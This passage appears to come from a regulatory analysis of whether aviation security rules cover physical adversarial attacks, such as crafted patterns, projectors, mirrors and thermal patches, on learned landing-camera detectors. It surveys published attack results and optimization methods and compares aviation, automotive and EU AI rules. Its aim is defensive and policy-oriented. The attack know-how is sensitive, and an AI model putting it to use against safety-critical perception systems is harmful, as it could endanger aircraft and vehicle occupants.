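The attacks in the second and third rows make it hard to limit IUEI to digital messages. Pilots and engineers call both spoofing, and a manufacturer would find it odd to assess an invented GPS message but ignore a rebroadcast one that shifts the aircraft's calculated position just as far. Yet the working group's explanation that "electronic means digital" would probably exclude the forged landing beam. If regulators accept that beam as an IUEI anyway, they will find it harder to exclude the projector, which also sends a false analog signal into equipment built to receive such signals.

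A landing beam would still differ from light from the ground because it has a legitimate transmitter and a published format, so a beam sent by anyone else is clearly forged. Light from the ground in general has no authorized sender, but a projector that copies runway lights comes close to forgery because real runway lights have an operator and a standard pattern.

The parked vehicle is the better comparison for the cloth. Large metal objects near a landing-system antenna reflect its beam and can bend the guidance, so airports keep certain areas clear during low-visibility landings. In 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 ran off the runway at Munich during an automatic landing after a departing aircraft accidentally disturbed the beam. Somebody could park a truck in the same area on purpose, and the receiver would then guide the aircraft to the wrong place using a real signal from the real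 transmitter. IATA treats reflection of GPS signals as a cause of error separate from spoofing, and neither the working group nor the regulators' papers on IUEI suggest that a misplaced truck would be an electronic interaction. The precedent therefore gives little support for extending the definition to the white pattern.

The reasons for relieving individual manufacturers of responsibility are also weaker for a landing camera. GPS and ADS-B are shared systems, and a manufacturer that changed them on its own could make its aircraft incompatible with everyone else's. A landing camera's manufacturer can change the lens, the detector or the other sensors that check the result without requiring changes to other aircraft.

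## What crafted objects and signals do to learned detectors

The maker of a landing camera can improve the detector or add other sensors. How much these measures matter depends on how well something like the white pattern would work. The most similar experiments involve small drones, or the detection of vehicles and people by cameras, radar and laser scanners. The attack nearly always succeeded in some of these experiments and nearly always failed in others.

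### How an attacker chooses the pattern

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learned program go wrong. Making one is a little like training in reverse, because the attacker keeps the detector's internal numbers fixed and repeatedly adjusts the picture in the direction that increases the error.

A pattern tuned to one photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. Attackers therefore tune it to many simulated views at once, a method that Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, credit to Athalye and colleagues. In general form, the attacker looks for

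δ* = arg max over δ in P of E[ J( f( A(s, δ, t) ) ) ]

Here δ is the pattern, P is the set of patterns the attacker could produce, s is a scene, and t is one set of viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and lighting. A(s, δ, t) is the image the camera would record with the pattern in that scene under those conditions. The detector is f, and J measures how wrong its answer is. E averages J over many scenes and conditions, and δ* is the pattern with the highest average. For the landing camera, J could be the score the detector gives to a runway in the field.

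Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, wanted a detector to overlook cars, so they looked for the pattern that makes this quantity as small as possible:

max(S) + a·NPS(δ) + b·TV(δ)

S is the set of scores that the detector gives to possible cars in the image, so max(S) is the score of its most confident detection. NPS grows when the pattern contains colours a printer cannot reproduce, and TV grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The constants a and b weight these two penalties. The TV penalty limits which patterns the attacker can use, but it made the attack more effective in one simulated comparison. Patterns around a car lowered the detector's scores by 33 percent without the penalty and by 79 percent with it.

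Calculating the pattern is easiest in a white-box attack, where the attacker has the detector's internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker tunes the pattern on another detector and hopes it also works on the target. An aircraft maker would presumably keep its detector secret, so black-box results are usually the better guide to the risk, unless the attacker can buy the equipment and take it apart.

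### The first physical attacks

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers showed that adversarial examples could still work when made into physical objects. Stickers made a research model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a printed sheet made a detector fail to detect the person holding it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists reported success rates of 63.5 percent for a road-sign attack from 2018 and 60.5 percent for one from 2019. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, in a car on the road.

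Other teams attacked lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflected pulses. According to the survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), Petit and colleagues replayed a scanner's pulses from another place to make objects seem nearer or farther than they were. A later team hid a whole car from lidar detection 80 percent of the time by putting a specially shaped object on its roof.

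### Cameras on aircraft and drones

*LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents datasets for automatic landing, describes learned landing systems that developers have tried in flight or in simulators. These systems cover much of the approach, from finding the runway to guiding the aircraft. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) names robustness to adversarial attacks as one of three significant challenges for runway detectors.

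The closest outdoor experiments concern cameras that look down on vehicles. Earlier work such as *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) hid parked aircraft with fairly small patches, but only by pasting them into existing images. Woo and Lee report tests with printed patterns on and around three cars, filmed from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. With a pattern on the roof, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. Patterns laid around the car had worked better in simulation but generally did worse outdoors, probably because small placement errors and changes of viewpoint made them less effective. The caption to the outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so these measurements may be older than the paper.

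An attack that lowers a detector's confidence in a car hides the car only if the score falls below the reporting threshold. If a detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, a drop to 20 percent of the normal score leaves 0.18 and the detector misses the car, but a drop to 75 percent leaves about 0.68 and the detector still reports it.

Shrestha and colleagues were more careful to separate the effect of the pattern from that of sticking any object on a vehicle, comparing each attack with a control decal of the same size. In simulation, their pattern fooled a pixel-labelling program in 69 percent of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. Against four programs that draw boxes around vehicles, it never beat the control by more than 2.6 percentage points.

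They then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances scaled to match the simulated heights. It did not fool the detector in any of the 21 usable pairs of photographs. Even if the true success rate were 13.3 percent, there would be a 5 percent chance of 21 failures ((1 − 0.133)²¹ ≈ 0.05), so the test cannot rule out the 12 percent rate that the simulation predicted. The result therefore does not show that the attack fails in reality, though two earlier studies also found that overhead attacks lose much of their strength in physical tests.

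In one test relevant to landing, a separate pattern was tuned to each of 24 views, and every pattern worked on its own view. A single printable pattern tuned to all vehicles, heights and placements worked on 42 percent of the same views. Airliners follow nearly the same path to a runway, so an attacker there would have a narrower range of views to cover. However, the camera sees the ground almost edge-on during a normal three-degree approach, which is less favourable to the attacker. A flat strip 100 metres long looks only as tall as an upright board of about 5 metres.

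The best evidence that a printed object can steer an aircraft comes from small drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person and tries to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone treats the person as farther away and moves closer. In *FlyTrap* (2025), Xie, Fakih and colleagues printed patterns on umbrellas that made the tracking software lock onto a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person.

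When the attackers had full knowledge of the software, their best patterns brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone in these trials and moved it as the software would have. The team also flew three commercial drones whose software they did not know, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed, but it came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, on 60 percent of flights. The DJI Neo crashed on 60 percent of flights and the HoverAir on 80 percent. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones, but it changed where real aircraft flew, and the attacker only had to open the umbrella.

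### Thermal imagers, radar and laser scanners

Thermal imagers detect the infrared radiation that objects give off, so an attacker has to change how warm something looks. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, put insulating patches inside ordinary-looking clothes. Eight volunteers wore the clothes while turning in front of a thermal camera at 3, 5 and 7 metres. The detector missed them in 80 percent of indoor images and 77 percent of outdoor ones. With the same number of patches placed at random, the detector missed them in 27 and 23 percent, so most of the effect came from the arrangement. The attack weakened quickly beyond 8 metres. In simulation, a pattern that evaded its intended detector 86 percent of the time evaded nine others only 26 to 58 percent of the time. Tuning the pattern to three detectors at once raised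 that range to 70 to 81 percent.

Other teams have built thermal patterns that can change. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that early attacks with light bulbs and heating films needed a power supply and careful control. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes a panel of 24 cells that radiate more or less strongly as the voltage is adjusted, without changing temperature. An attacker could switch patterns as conditions change, which a printed sheet does not allow.

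An attacker can transmit false radar echoes or alter the real ones. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes MadRadar, a system that works out an unknown car radar's settings in real time and then adds false objects or removes or shifts real ones. It also covers small reflecting tags, which worked in the laboratory but which nobody had verified in moving traffic. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) explains how specially structured surfaces can create or suppress radar targets without transmitting anything. These surfaces work because the radar's software treats every reflection as natural.

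Researchers have extended lidar attacks from parked equipment to moving vehicles. Many robots and cars find their position by matching each laser scan to earlier scans or a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports using false laser returns to push a moving vehicle off its planned path. That method often failed in places full of distinctive shapes, such as city streets, where a few false points have little influence on the match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made it work there by varying the shape and timing of the false points.

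In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), plain mirrors can hide a real object or make a false one appear by redirecting the scanner's own beam, so an attacker may not need a laser.

A successful attack on a sensor does not necessarily cause an accident. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how errors pass from sensors to driving decisions. In its analysis, hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision only if the vehicle prioritizes lidar over its other sensors, the attack continues without much interruption, and the object is close and moving.

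### Attacks that failed on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested published methods for hiding road signs from detectors on four car models from leading brands, using stop signs and 25 mph signs and without access to the cars' software. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. However, one attack that had succeeded less than 20 percent of the time on research models worked every time on one commercial function.

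Part of the reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide a sign, the attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 percent chance of succeeding at each, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants the car to detect a false sign, because one success is enough. Even if the attack has only a 10 percent chance of working at each moment, the chance of at least one success in ten moments is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The same reasoning applies to a false runway, so a landing system that keeps a runway in memory after one detection could be easier to fool than one that doesn't. Designers could avoid this by requiring several detections in a row before the system accepts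 a runway.

### Random misses and deliberate ones

That remedy works well against random errors but may do little against an attack. The following figures are invented, purely to illustrate the difference. Suppose a camera looks for aircraft standing on the runway, and its detector misses an aircraft in one frame out of 1,000, at random and independently. The system fails only if the detector misses five frames in a row. The chance of that is

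(1/1,000)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵

Suppose a crafted object defeats the detector in every frame of 60 percent of approaches. The chance of five misses in a row is then 0.6. Requiring five misses instead of one adds no protection, because the same object causes all five.

The 0.6 probability applies only when someone carries out the attack. If that happened on one approach in a million, the probability per approach would be 6 × 10⁻⁷, still 600 million times the figure for random misses.

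The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ would be too optimistic even without an attacker, since fog or low sun can hide an aircraft for many frames. Engineers can at least find out how often fog occurs and test the detector in it, but testing on more ordinary images does not measure the chance of a successful attack. A million such images would give a precise estimate of the one-in-1,000 rate but might include no crafted objects.

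### How far defences go

One defence is to train the detector on images of attacks. Zhu and colleagues tested this and eight other methods in simulation. It worked best, but reduced the attack's success rate only from 86 to 75 percent. In a related method, a tenth of the training images contained randomly placed patches. Raising that share to a fifth or more reduced the detector's accuracy on ordinary images by over 10 percent.

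A few defences come with a mathematical guarantee. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) describes a program that can prove, for a given image, that no patch of a certain size could change its answer. It gave a correct answer, with such a proof against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, for 60 percent of test images. The images were only 32 pixels square and each showed a single object, so the task was much simpler than finding a runway in a full-size picture. A guarantee limited to small patches would also not cover a pattern the size of a field.

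A defence built for a particular attack can score very highly, but that score is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows about the defence and designs around it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found that existing defences failed against its attack, then presented a new defence with an F1 score of up to 99 percent. An F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms into one figure.

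Xie and colleagues tuned their umbrella patterns to avoid the defences they faced. One defence checks whether the tracked box moves as a person's would. It raised the alarm in 61 percent of cases against the original patterns and in 3 percent against the tuned ones. A second defence compares the tracker's output with that of separate software that detects people and their posture. Its alarm rate fell from 89 to 52 percent, but an ordinary umbrella set it off more often than the tuned patterns did, 66 percent of the time.

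Comparing the detector with a different kind of sensor seems more promising for aircraft. Nagata and colleagues detected false lidar positions by using motion sensors to estimate how far the vehicle had moved. An attacker with a laser cannot easily alter those sensors, and airliners already carry good ones. They could expose a sudden sideways jump in the runway position reported by a landing camera, but perhaps not a false runway that the camera had reported from the start. Detecting that would also require the real runway's location, from a map and a trustworthy aircraft position.

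Designers who use cross-checks must also decide what the system should do when sensors disagree. *Seeing is Deceiving* points out that cameras and lidar often disagree for reasons other than an attack, such as darkness. If a car brakes whenever they disagree, it is safe from some attacks, but anyone with a mirror can stop it. The equivalent for an airliner is probably abandoning the landing. That is much better than landing in a field, but an attacker could cause it repeatedly.

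### Which attacks the definition would admit

Specialists in drone security tend to treat all these attacks as one subject. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) groups altered image streams, printed patches, projected light and decoys as "visual sensor spoofing". *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes engineers from Collins Aerospace, lists patches that hide aircraft alongside malware and forged GPS signals. Whether an attack meets the definition of IUEI, however, depends on where it enters the path from scene to decision.

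| Attack | Entry point | What the definition would have to mean to admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images altered inside the aircraft | A | Any reading admits it |
| False laser pulses, transmitted radar echoes, projected images | C | "Electronic" includes analog signals, and the exclusions cover only damage and loss of function |
| Printed patterns, insulated clothing, shaped objects | D | As for C, and "electronic" also includes what happens inside the sensor after it detects an ordinary object |
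| Mirrors and passive radar surfaces | D | The same as for printed patterns |
| Electrically switched thermal panels | between C and D | The same as for C if operating the panel counts as an electronic activity, otherwise the same as for printed patterns |

*Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) gives an example of the first row. The attacker alters a drone's camera images so that a landing marker appears to be somewhere else. Physically moving the marker could cause much the same error, but only altering the images is clearly an IUEI.

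The line between C and D is hard to draw for mirrors and thermal panels. A laser and a mirror can make a lidar detect the same false obstacle, but only the laser adds energy of its own. Everything in a thermal imager's view emits radiation, so altering an object also alters the energy it emits. A manufacturer that had to assess lasers but not mirrors would probably need the same defence against both.

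### Whether it matters that the detector is learned

Sensing methods that involve no training have been fooled too. The 2021 survey describes an attack on drones that hold their position by tracking the ground's texture. The attackers projected an image onto the ground and moved it, and the drone followed. The marker-finding software in the altered-image attack also used conventional methods, and matching laser scans usually relies on geometry.

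No published wording of IUEI depends on how a system reaches its decision. If the moving projection counts as IUEI, it does so whether or not the software is learned. This weakens any argument that learned detectors need a new category of threat.

Learning makes the problem harder because nobody can list what a learned detector will accept, whereas an engineer can read the rules of a conventional marker finder and see what shapes it will accept. An attacker can also search for a learned detector's mistakes automatically, and the patterns this search finds may look harmless. Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people, and about 6 percent found the umbrella pattern suspicious. A pilot or a patrol might likewise ignore a pattern in a field because it does not look like a runway to them.

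The umbrellas also complicate the argument over "forged data". One pattern resembled a standing person, so it was a forgery in the ordinary sense, while another was an abstract cascade of shapes. When the attackers knew the software, the abstract pattern brought the hand-carried drone within half a metre every time, and the human-shaped one never did. Only the human-shaped pattern fooled the commercial drones. If "forged data" covers only things that people would recognise as imitations, it would include the pattern that worked on unfamiliar equipment and exclude the one that worked best when the attackers knew the software.

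## Which other rules cover a deliberately fooled detector

If regulators adopt the middle reading of the exclusions, neither the projector nor the white pattern would count as IUEI. The maker of the landing camera would still have to satisfy safety rules and, increasingly, rules on artificial intelligence. To oblige the maker to deal with the pattern, one of these rules must cover deliberate deception and apply to aircraft makers.

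### EASA's concept paper and the way back to IUEI

EASA publishes its expectations for machine learning in "concept papers", which give applicants guidance before binding rules exist. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them and includes three objectives on information security. The applicant should identify security risks that could affect safety, including threats specific to AI (IS-01), document a way of reducing those risks (IS-02), and provide evidence that it works (IS-03).

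EASA suggests that applicants consider three kinds of attack to meet IS-01. In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for small changes to the program's inputs that cause large changes in its outputs. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters data so that the program behaves as they want. In an "oracle" attack, the attacker feeds the program chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare one of the other attacks.

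Evasion is the closest match to the landing camera case, but an imperfect one, because white cloth across a field is not a small change to the scene, even if it fills only a small part of the picture. EASA also does not specify whether the attacker must alter the image data or may alter what the camera sees. It only suggests addressing the listed attacks, writing that the applicant "could" do so.

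The agency says no protection has proved effective in all cases, and it warns that an AI system's defences may weaken faster than those of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely when somebody attacks them in a way the designers did not foresee. Ghazanfari and colleagues list possible protections for air-taxi cameras, such as checking the camera's picture against the shapes a laser scanner measures and raising an alarm when an image looks unlike the training data.

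For equipment on board aircraft, EASA then refers applicants to AMC 20-42, "contextualised" for machine learning. AMC 20-42 is about threats from IUEI, so an applicant who considers the white pattern under IS-01 and follows this reference could reach a definition that probably excludes the pattern.

The reference can also be read more broadly. EASA wrote that security threats "could be" the consequences of IUEI, which leaves room for threats that are not. "Contextualised" may mean that evasion should be assessed too, whatever route the attacker takes. This seems the better interpretation, because IS-01 covers threats that AI introduces, and a crafted scene that fools the detector is one of the most obvious. But a concept paper cannot widen a certification specification, so a maker who preferred the narrow interpretation would not break any rule.

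### The machine learning standard

SAE International, an American standards body for vehicles and aircraft, has worked with EUROCAE since 2019 on a standard for developing learned software, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Publication has slipped repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) expected the first public version in the second quarter of 2025. By August 2025 the target was June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

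SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the FAA, describes the committee's seventh draft, which excludes information security from its scope. The draft treats sensors and other supporting hardware as "random hardware", which in safety engineering means equipment that fails by chance, but a camera that accurately records a deceptive pattern has not failed. In the slides, safety in machine learning also means performance at agreed thresholds, so the developer has to show how well the detector performs but has no separate duty to look for inputs that an attacker might choose.

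The landing camera might not qualify for the standard even without an attacker. The first issue only goes up to assurance level C, the level for major failure conditions, so an applicant whose hazard assessment calls for a higher level cannot use it. Steering an airliner towards the wrong spot without warning would probably be hazardous or catastrophic, which calls for a higher level. The maker could perhaps lower the detector's own level by adding an independent system that catches its errors.

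In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* warned that the committees were working on unintentional errors and ignoring attacks. Its subcommittee, with a chair from GE Aerospace and a vice chair from Boeing, wanted the first issue to cover security. It thought the DO-326A family might help secure the software on the aircraft but would be "insufficient for complete protection of the aircraft".

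However, the association's list of neglected threats does not quite include the white pattern. The list covers mainly corrupted training data, attackers who extract a model to study it, and conditions that prevent the model from running. The association also expected existing processes to deal largely with "vulnerabilities in code processing external inputs". That expectation is reasonable for a malformed file that crashes a program, but much less so for a valid image that the program misinterprets.

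The committee kept security out of the draft and took it up separately. In July 2025 it approved a new subgroup, SG9, whose planned work includes analyzing the gaps. EUROCAE now lists a report on information security concerns for AI-based aviation systems, which is also a draft due on 31 December 2026. Judging by its title, the report will assess concerns rather than set requirements that an applicant could comply with.

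If the subgroup treats crafted scenes as a matter for the DO-326A family, neither set of standards will cover them, because the machine learning standard leaves attacks to the security standards, and those cover only IUEI. If it identifies crafted scenes as a concern that existing standards miss, the committees will at least have a reason to write a requirement.

The Aerospace Industries Association predicted a different result from the gap. It argued that without guidance, applicants might be unable to show that their systems are secure, and regulators would then have to refuse approval. On that view, the landing camera would not enter service at all, rather than entering it unprotected. But this depends on the regulator asking for evidence about crafted scenes, which it would not do if it considered them outside the security rules.

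### EASA's proposed trustworthiness rules

EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. The public had three months to comment, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

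The proposal sets out a general framework, which a second notice will connect to the existing aviation regulations, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Until then, the framework contains nothing for an aircraft maker to comply with. In its plan for the work, EASA said it intended to amend all related certification specifications and the relevant means of compliance. It could then revise AMC 20-42 to state whether a crafted scene is a threat that applicants must assess.

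EASA's public descriptions do not suggest that deception is a priority. EASA told Halldale that the proposals address unintended behaviour, uncertain results, performance that varies over time, and data from outside the conditions the system was designed for, all of which can occur without an attacker. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) grouped its framework under four themes: AI assurance, explainability, human oversight and ethics. Security is not a separate theme, but the paper recommends asking applicants how they will detect cyber threats once a system is in service.

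EASA is extending its guidance to systems with less human supervision. In June it released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds further AI techniques and covers "advanced automation", in which the responsible person may be somewhere else or not present. Some of these operations would have no pilot looking out of the window, which is one of the few defences against a false runway that do not depend on the detector.

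### Robustness without an attacker

Rules that don't mention attackers can still help, because a robustness requirement need not depend on whether someone laid a cloth in the field to fool the detector. If the white plastic sheeting that farmers use to cover fields could make the detector report a runway, the maker would have to treat this as an ordinary defect, and the fix might also stop some deliberate patterns. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* lists the need for guarantees on robustness and on the absence of "unintended function" among the challenges of machine learning. Reporting a runway in a field is surely an unintended function, whoever caused it.

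The protection is limited because safety evidence deals in averages. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA describes estimating a model's error rate, adding margins that hold "on average over all inputs", and converting the result into a probability of failure. If p(x) is the probability of meeting scene x and e(x) is the chance of an error there, the average error rate is

E = Σ p(x)·e(x)

A scene that always fools the detector might occur by chance only once in 10¹² approaches. It would then add only 10⁻¹² to the average probability of the detector being fooled on an approach, which is too little to measure in any test. But if somebody builds that scene under an approach path, the next aircraft on that path is certain to meet it. The average was correct under the conditions the maker assumed, but it no longer applies because the attacker has changed them.

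EASA's advice on redundancy is more useful against an attacker. When a maker duplicates a function to make it more reliable, EASA wants a check that the two versions do not make the same errors. Followed strictly, this advice would discourage a maker from relying on two cameras with the same detector. But if the maker runs the check on ordinary images, two different detectors could appear independent and still share a weakness that only a crafted pattern reveals.

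### Where a doctored road sign belongs

Road vehicle regulators have dealt with the same boundary without adopting aviation's exclusions. If someone sticks strips of tape on a 30 km/h sign so that a car's camera reads it as 80, four documents might apply.

UN Regulation 155 is the binding rule among these. In the European Union and other places that apply it, a manufacturer cannot get approval for a new type of car without a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of that type. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and it does not exclude physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance.

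An annex to the road regulation lists cyber threats that the manufacturer must consider, including forged satellite navigation messages and interference with sensors. One entry describes using a magnet to tamper with the sensor on a gearbox, a trick some truck drivers have used to falsify their recorded driving hours. The sensor correctly measures the magnetic field around it, and nothing digital passes from the magnet to the vehicle. A similar trick on an aircraft, however, would probably not be an IUEI under the ASISP Working Group's explanation of "electronic".

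The list does not mention altered signs, but manufacturers cannot ignore them for that reason, because they must also consider other relevant risks. A manufacturer could argue that tape on a sign threatens the sign, not the car's electronic components. The magnet example weakens that argument, although a magnet, unlike the tape, has to be next to the vehicle.

ISO/SAE 21434 provides a method for the assessment, and none of its steps require the attack to be electronic. Engineers first identify what needs protection, here the correctness of the speed limit the car reads. They then describe the harm a wrong reading would cause and rate its severity. Next they describe how an attacker could cause a wrong reading and rate how feasible each attack is. Finally, they decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk.

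One of the standard's suggested ways to rate feasibility fits signs badly. It ranks attacks by how remotely the attacker can operate, from over a network (the most feasible) to physical access (the least). This makes sense when the attacker has to open the car and reach a computer, but someone who puts tape on a sign needs no access to the car, and one altered sign can affect every car that passes. An engineer who classified the tape as "physical" would underrate its feasibility. The standard also offers a method based on the attacker's time, skill, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, which would rate the tape more sensibly.

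ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system was not designed well enough for the situation. Developers look for conditions that trigger these weaknesses, such as a sign covered in snow or faded by the sun, then improve the function, restrict its use or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet.

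The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers the taped sign only if the tape doesn't count as one. Yet the weakness in the detector may be the same whether snow or tape exposes it. A sticker placed by someone who has never thought about cars reading signs falls somewhere between snow and a deliberate attack. A developer who tests with damaged and defaced signs would catch some deliberate attacks without having to classify them.

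ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this safety work to AI. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by errors in an AI component or by inadequate outputs, and guides developers on matters such as training data and testing. Its stated scope does not mention attackers. The taped sign could therefore expose an output that is inadequate under ISO/PAS 8800, but a duty to look for tape designed to fool the car would have to come from the cybersecurity rules.

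A sign used to fool a car's detector can still end up with no department responsible for it. The safety team may pass it to the security team because the act was deliberate, and the security team may return it because nobody touched the car. Unlike in aviation, the security team would have no written exclusion to cite.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act describes this kind of attack more fully than either industry's security rules do. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack. These include "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake", a phrase that also appears in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the catalogue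 entry for a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity.

This wording avoids most of the difficulties with IUEI. Article 15 expressly covers altering a system's outputs, so it does not matter that the camera recorded the field accurately. It applies "unauthorised" to the person, so there is no need to decide whether the light entering the lens was authorised. It does not require the attack to be electronic or exclude physical means.

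The attacker designed the cloth to produce a particular image, so that image is in any ordinary sense an input designed to cause a mistake, even though the attacker never touched the image itself. The words "where appropriate" leave developers more room to argue that a certain attack is too unlikely to justify a defence. The draft standard should limit that room, since it aims to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate.

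Aircraft makers do not have to comply with Article 15 directly, because the Act treats several industries with their own approval systems separately, including aviation and motor vehicles. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the institutions writing aviation rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when those rules concern AI safety components. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to do this. Article 15 therefore applies to the landing camera only as far as EASA adopts its requirements into aviation rules. EASA could take a requirement into account by deciding that AMC 20-42 already satisfies it, in which case the maker's obligations would again depend on IUEI.

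The timetable is also uncertain. In 2025 the European Commission said most provisions on high-risk systems would start to apply in August 2026 or August 2027. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments in March 2026 to a proposal that would change the Act, so those dates may no longer hold.

The Act exempts military systems that makers supply, or armed forces use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A missile warning system built only for air force transports would be exempt. If a company adapted the same detector for civil airliners, the exemption would not cover that version, but the special treatment of aviation would.

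### A vocabulary for attacks on machine learning

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Evasion attacks happen after training and can use physical objects, such as printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition and stickers on road signs.

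Under this scheme, the white pattern and an image altered by malware inside the aircraft are both evasion attacks on the integrity of the detector's output. The category doesn't depend on the attack's physical route, whereas aviation's definition starts from that route.

The NIST taxonomy imposes no requirements, but a regulator could use it. A rule that required protection from evasion attacks "as NIST uses the term" would cover the cloth without reopening the arguments over "electronic" and "interface".

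### Coverage by entry point

The table shows how far each document covers the four entry points, using the middle reading for the DO-326A family. "Covered" means the text fairly clearly includes a deliberate attack at that point. "Partly" means the text includes only accidental equivalents, or its wording leaves real doubt. "Silent" means the text either doesn't address the attack or excludes it. The entries for the draft standard and NPA 2025-07 are based on their drafters' public descriptions.

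| Document | A: altered data | B: forged message | C: aimed energy | D: altered object | Does it bind the landing camera's maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-326A family | covered | covered | silent | silent | in effect, through certification |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | covered | covered | partly | partly | no, guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | silent | silent | partly | partly | not yet |
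| ED-324 / ARP6983 draft | silent | silent | partly | partly | not yet, and only up to level C |
| UN Regulation 155 | covered | covered | covered | partly | no, road vehicles |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | covered | covered | covered | partly | no, road vehicles |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | silent | silent | partly | partly | no, road vehicles |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | covered | covered | covered | covered | only through EASA's rules |
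| NIST taxonomy | covered | covered | covered | covered | no, vocabulary |

The gap is in columns C and D. Several documents cover a deliberate attack with a projector, and two cover the cloth, but none of them directly binds the maker of an airliner's landing camera. The general safety rule does not reliably fill the gap, because the ASISP panel understood it to exclude intentional failure. The remaining duty is to make the detector robust against chance events.

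EASA and the FAA could close the gap for an individual aircraft without waiting for new standards, because both can attach a special condition to a novel design. They could take much of the text from objective IS-01, adding a sentence to say that evasion includes changes to the scene in front of the sensor. The condition would also have to avoid defining the threat as IUEI.

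## What happens if the security process takes in physical spoofing

If a regulator issued such a condition, or decided that IUEI includes deceptive scenes, the landing camera's maker would have to take the white pattern through the process in DO-326A and DO-356A, as it would malware. The process handles the consequences of a false runway position well, but it is less suited to a lens that anyone can put something in front of, or to a weakness that no programmer wrote into the software.

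Blecken and colleagues describe a security process that runs in parallel with system design and safety assessment, beginning with preliminary security assessments of the whole aircraft and of each system. EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020), which introduced AMC 20-42, outlines the steps. The applicant describes the environment, identifies what needs protection and how an attacker could reach it, and assesses the safety consequences. The applicant then evaluates the level of threat and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the applicant adds protection and reevaluates the risk until every remaining risk is acceptable.

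For the landing camera, the most important threat condition is a wrong runway position on final approach with no warning to the crew.

### The security plan and the perimeter

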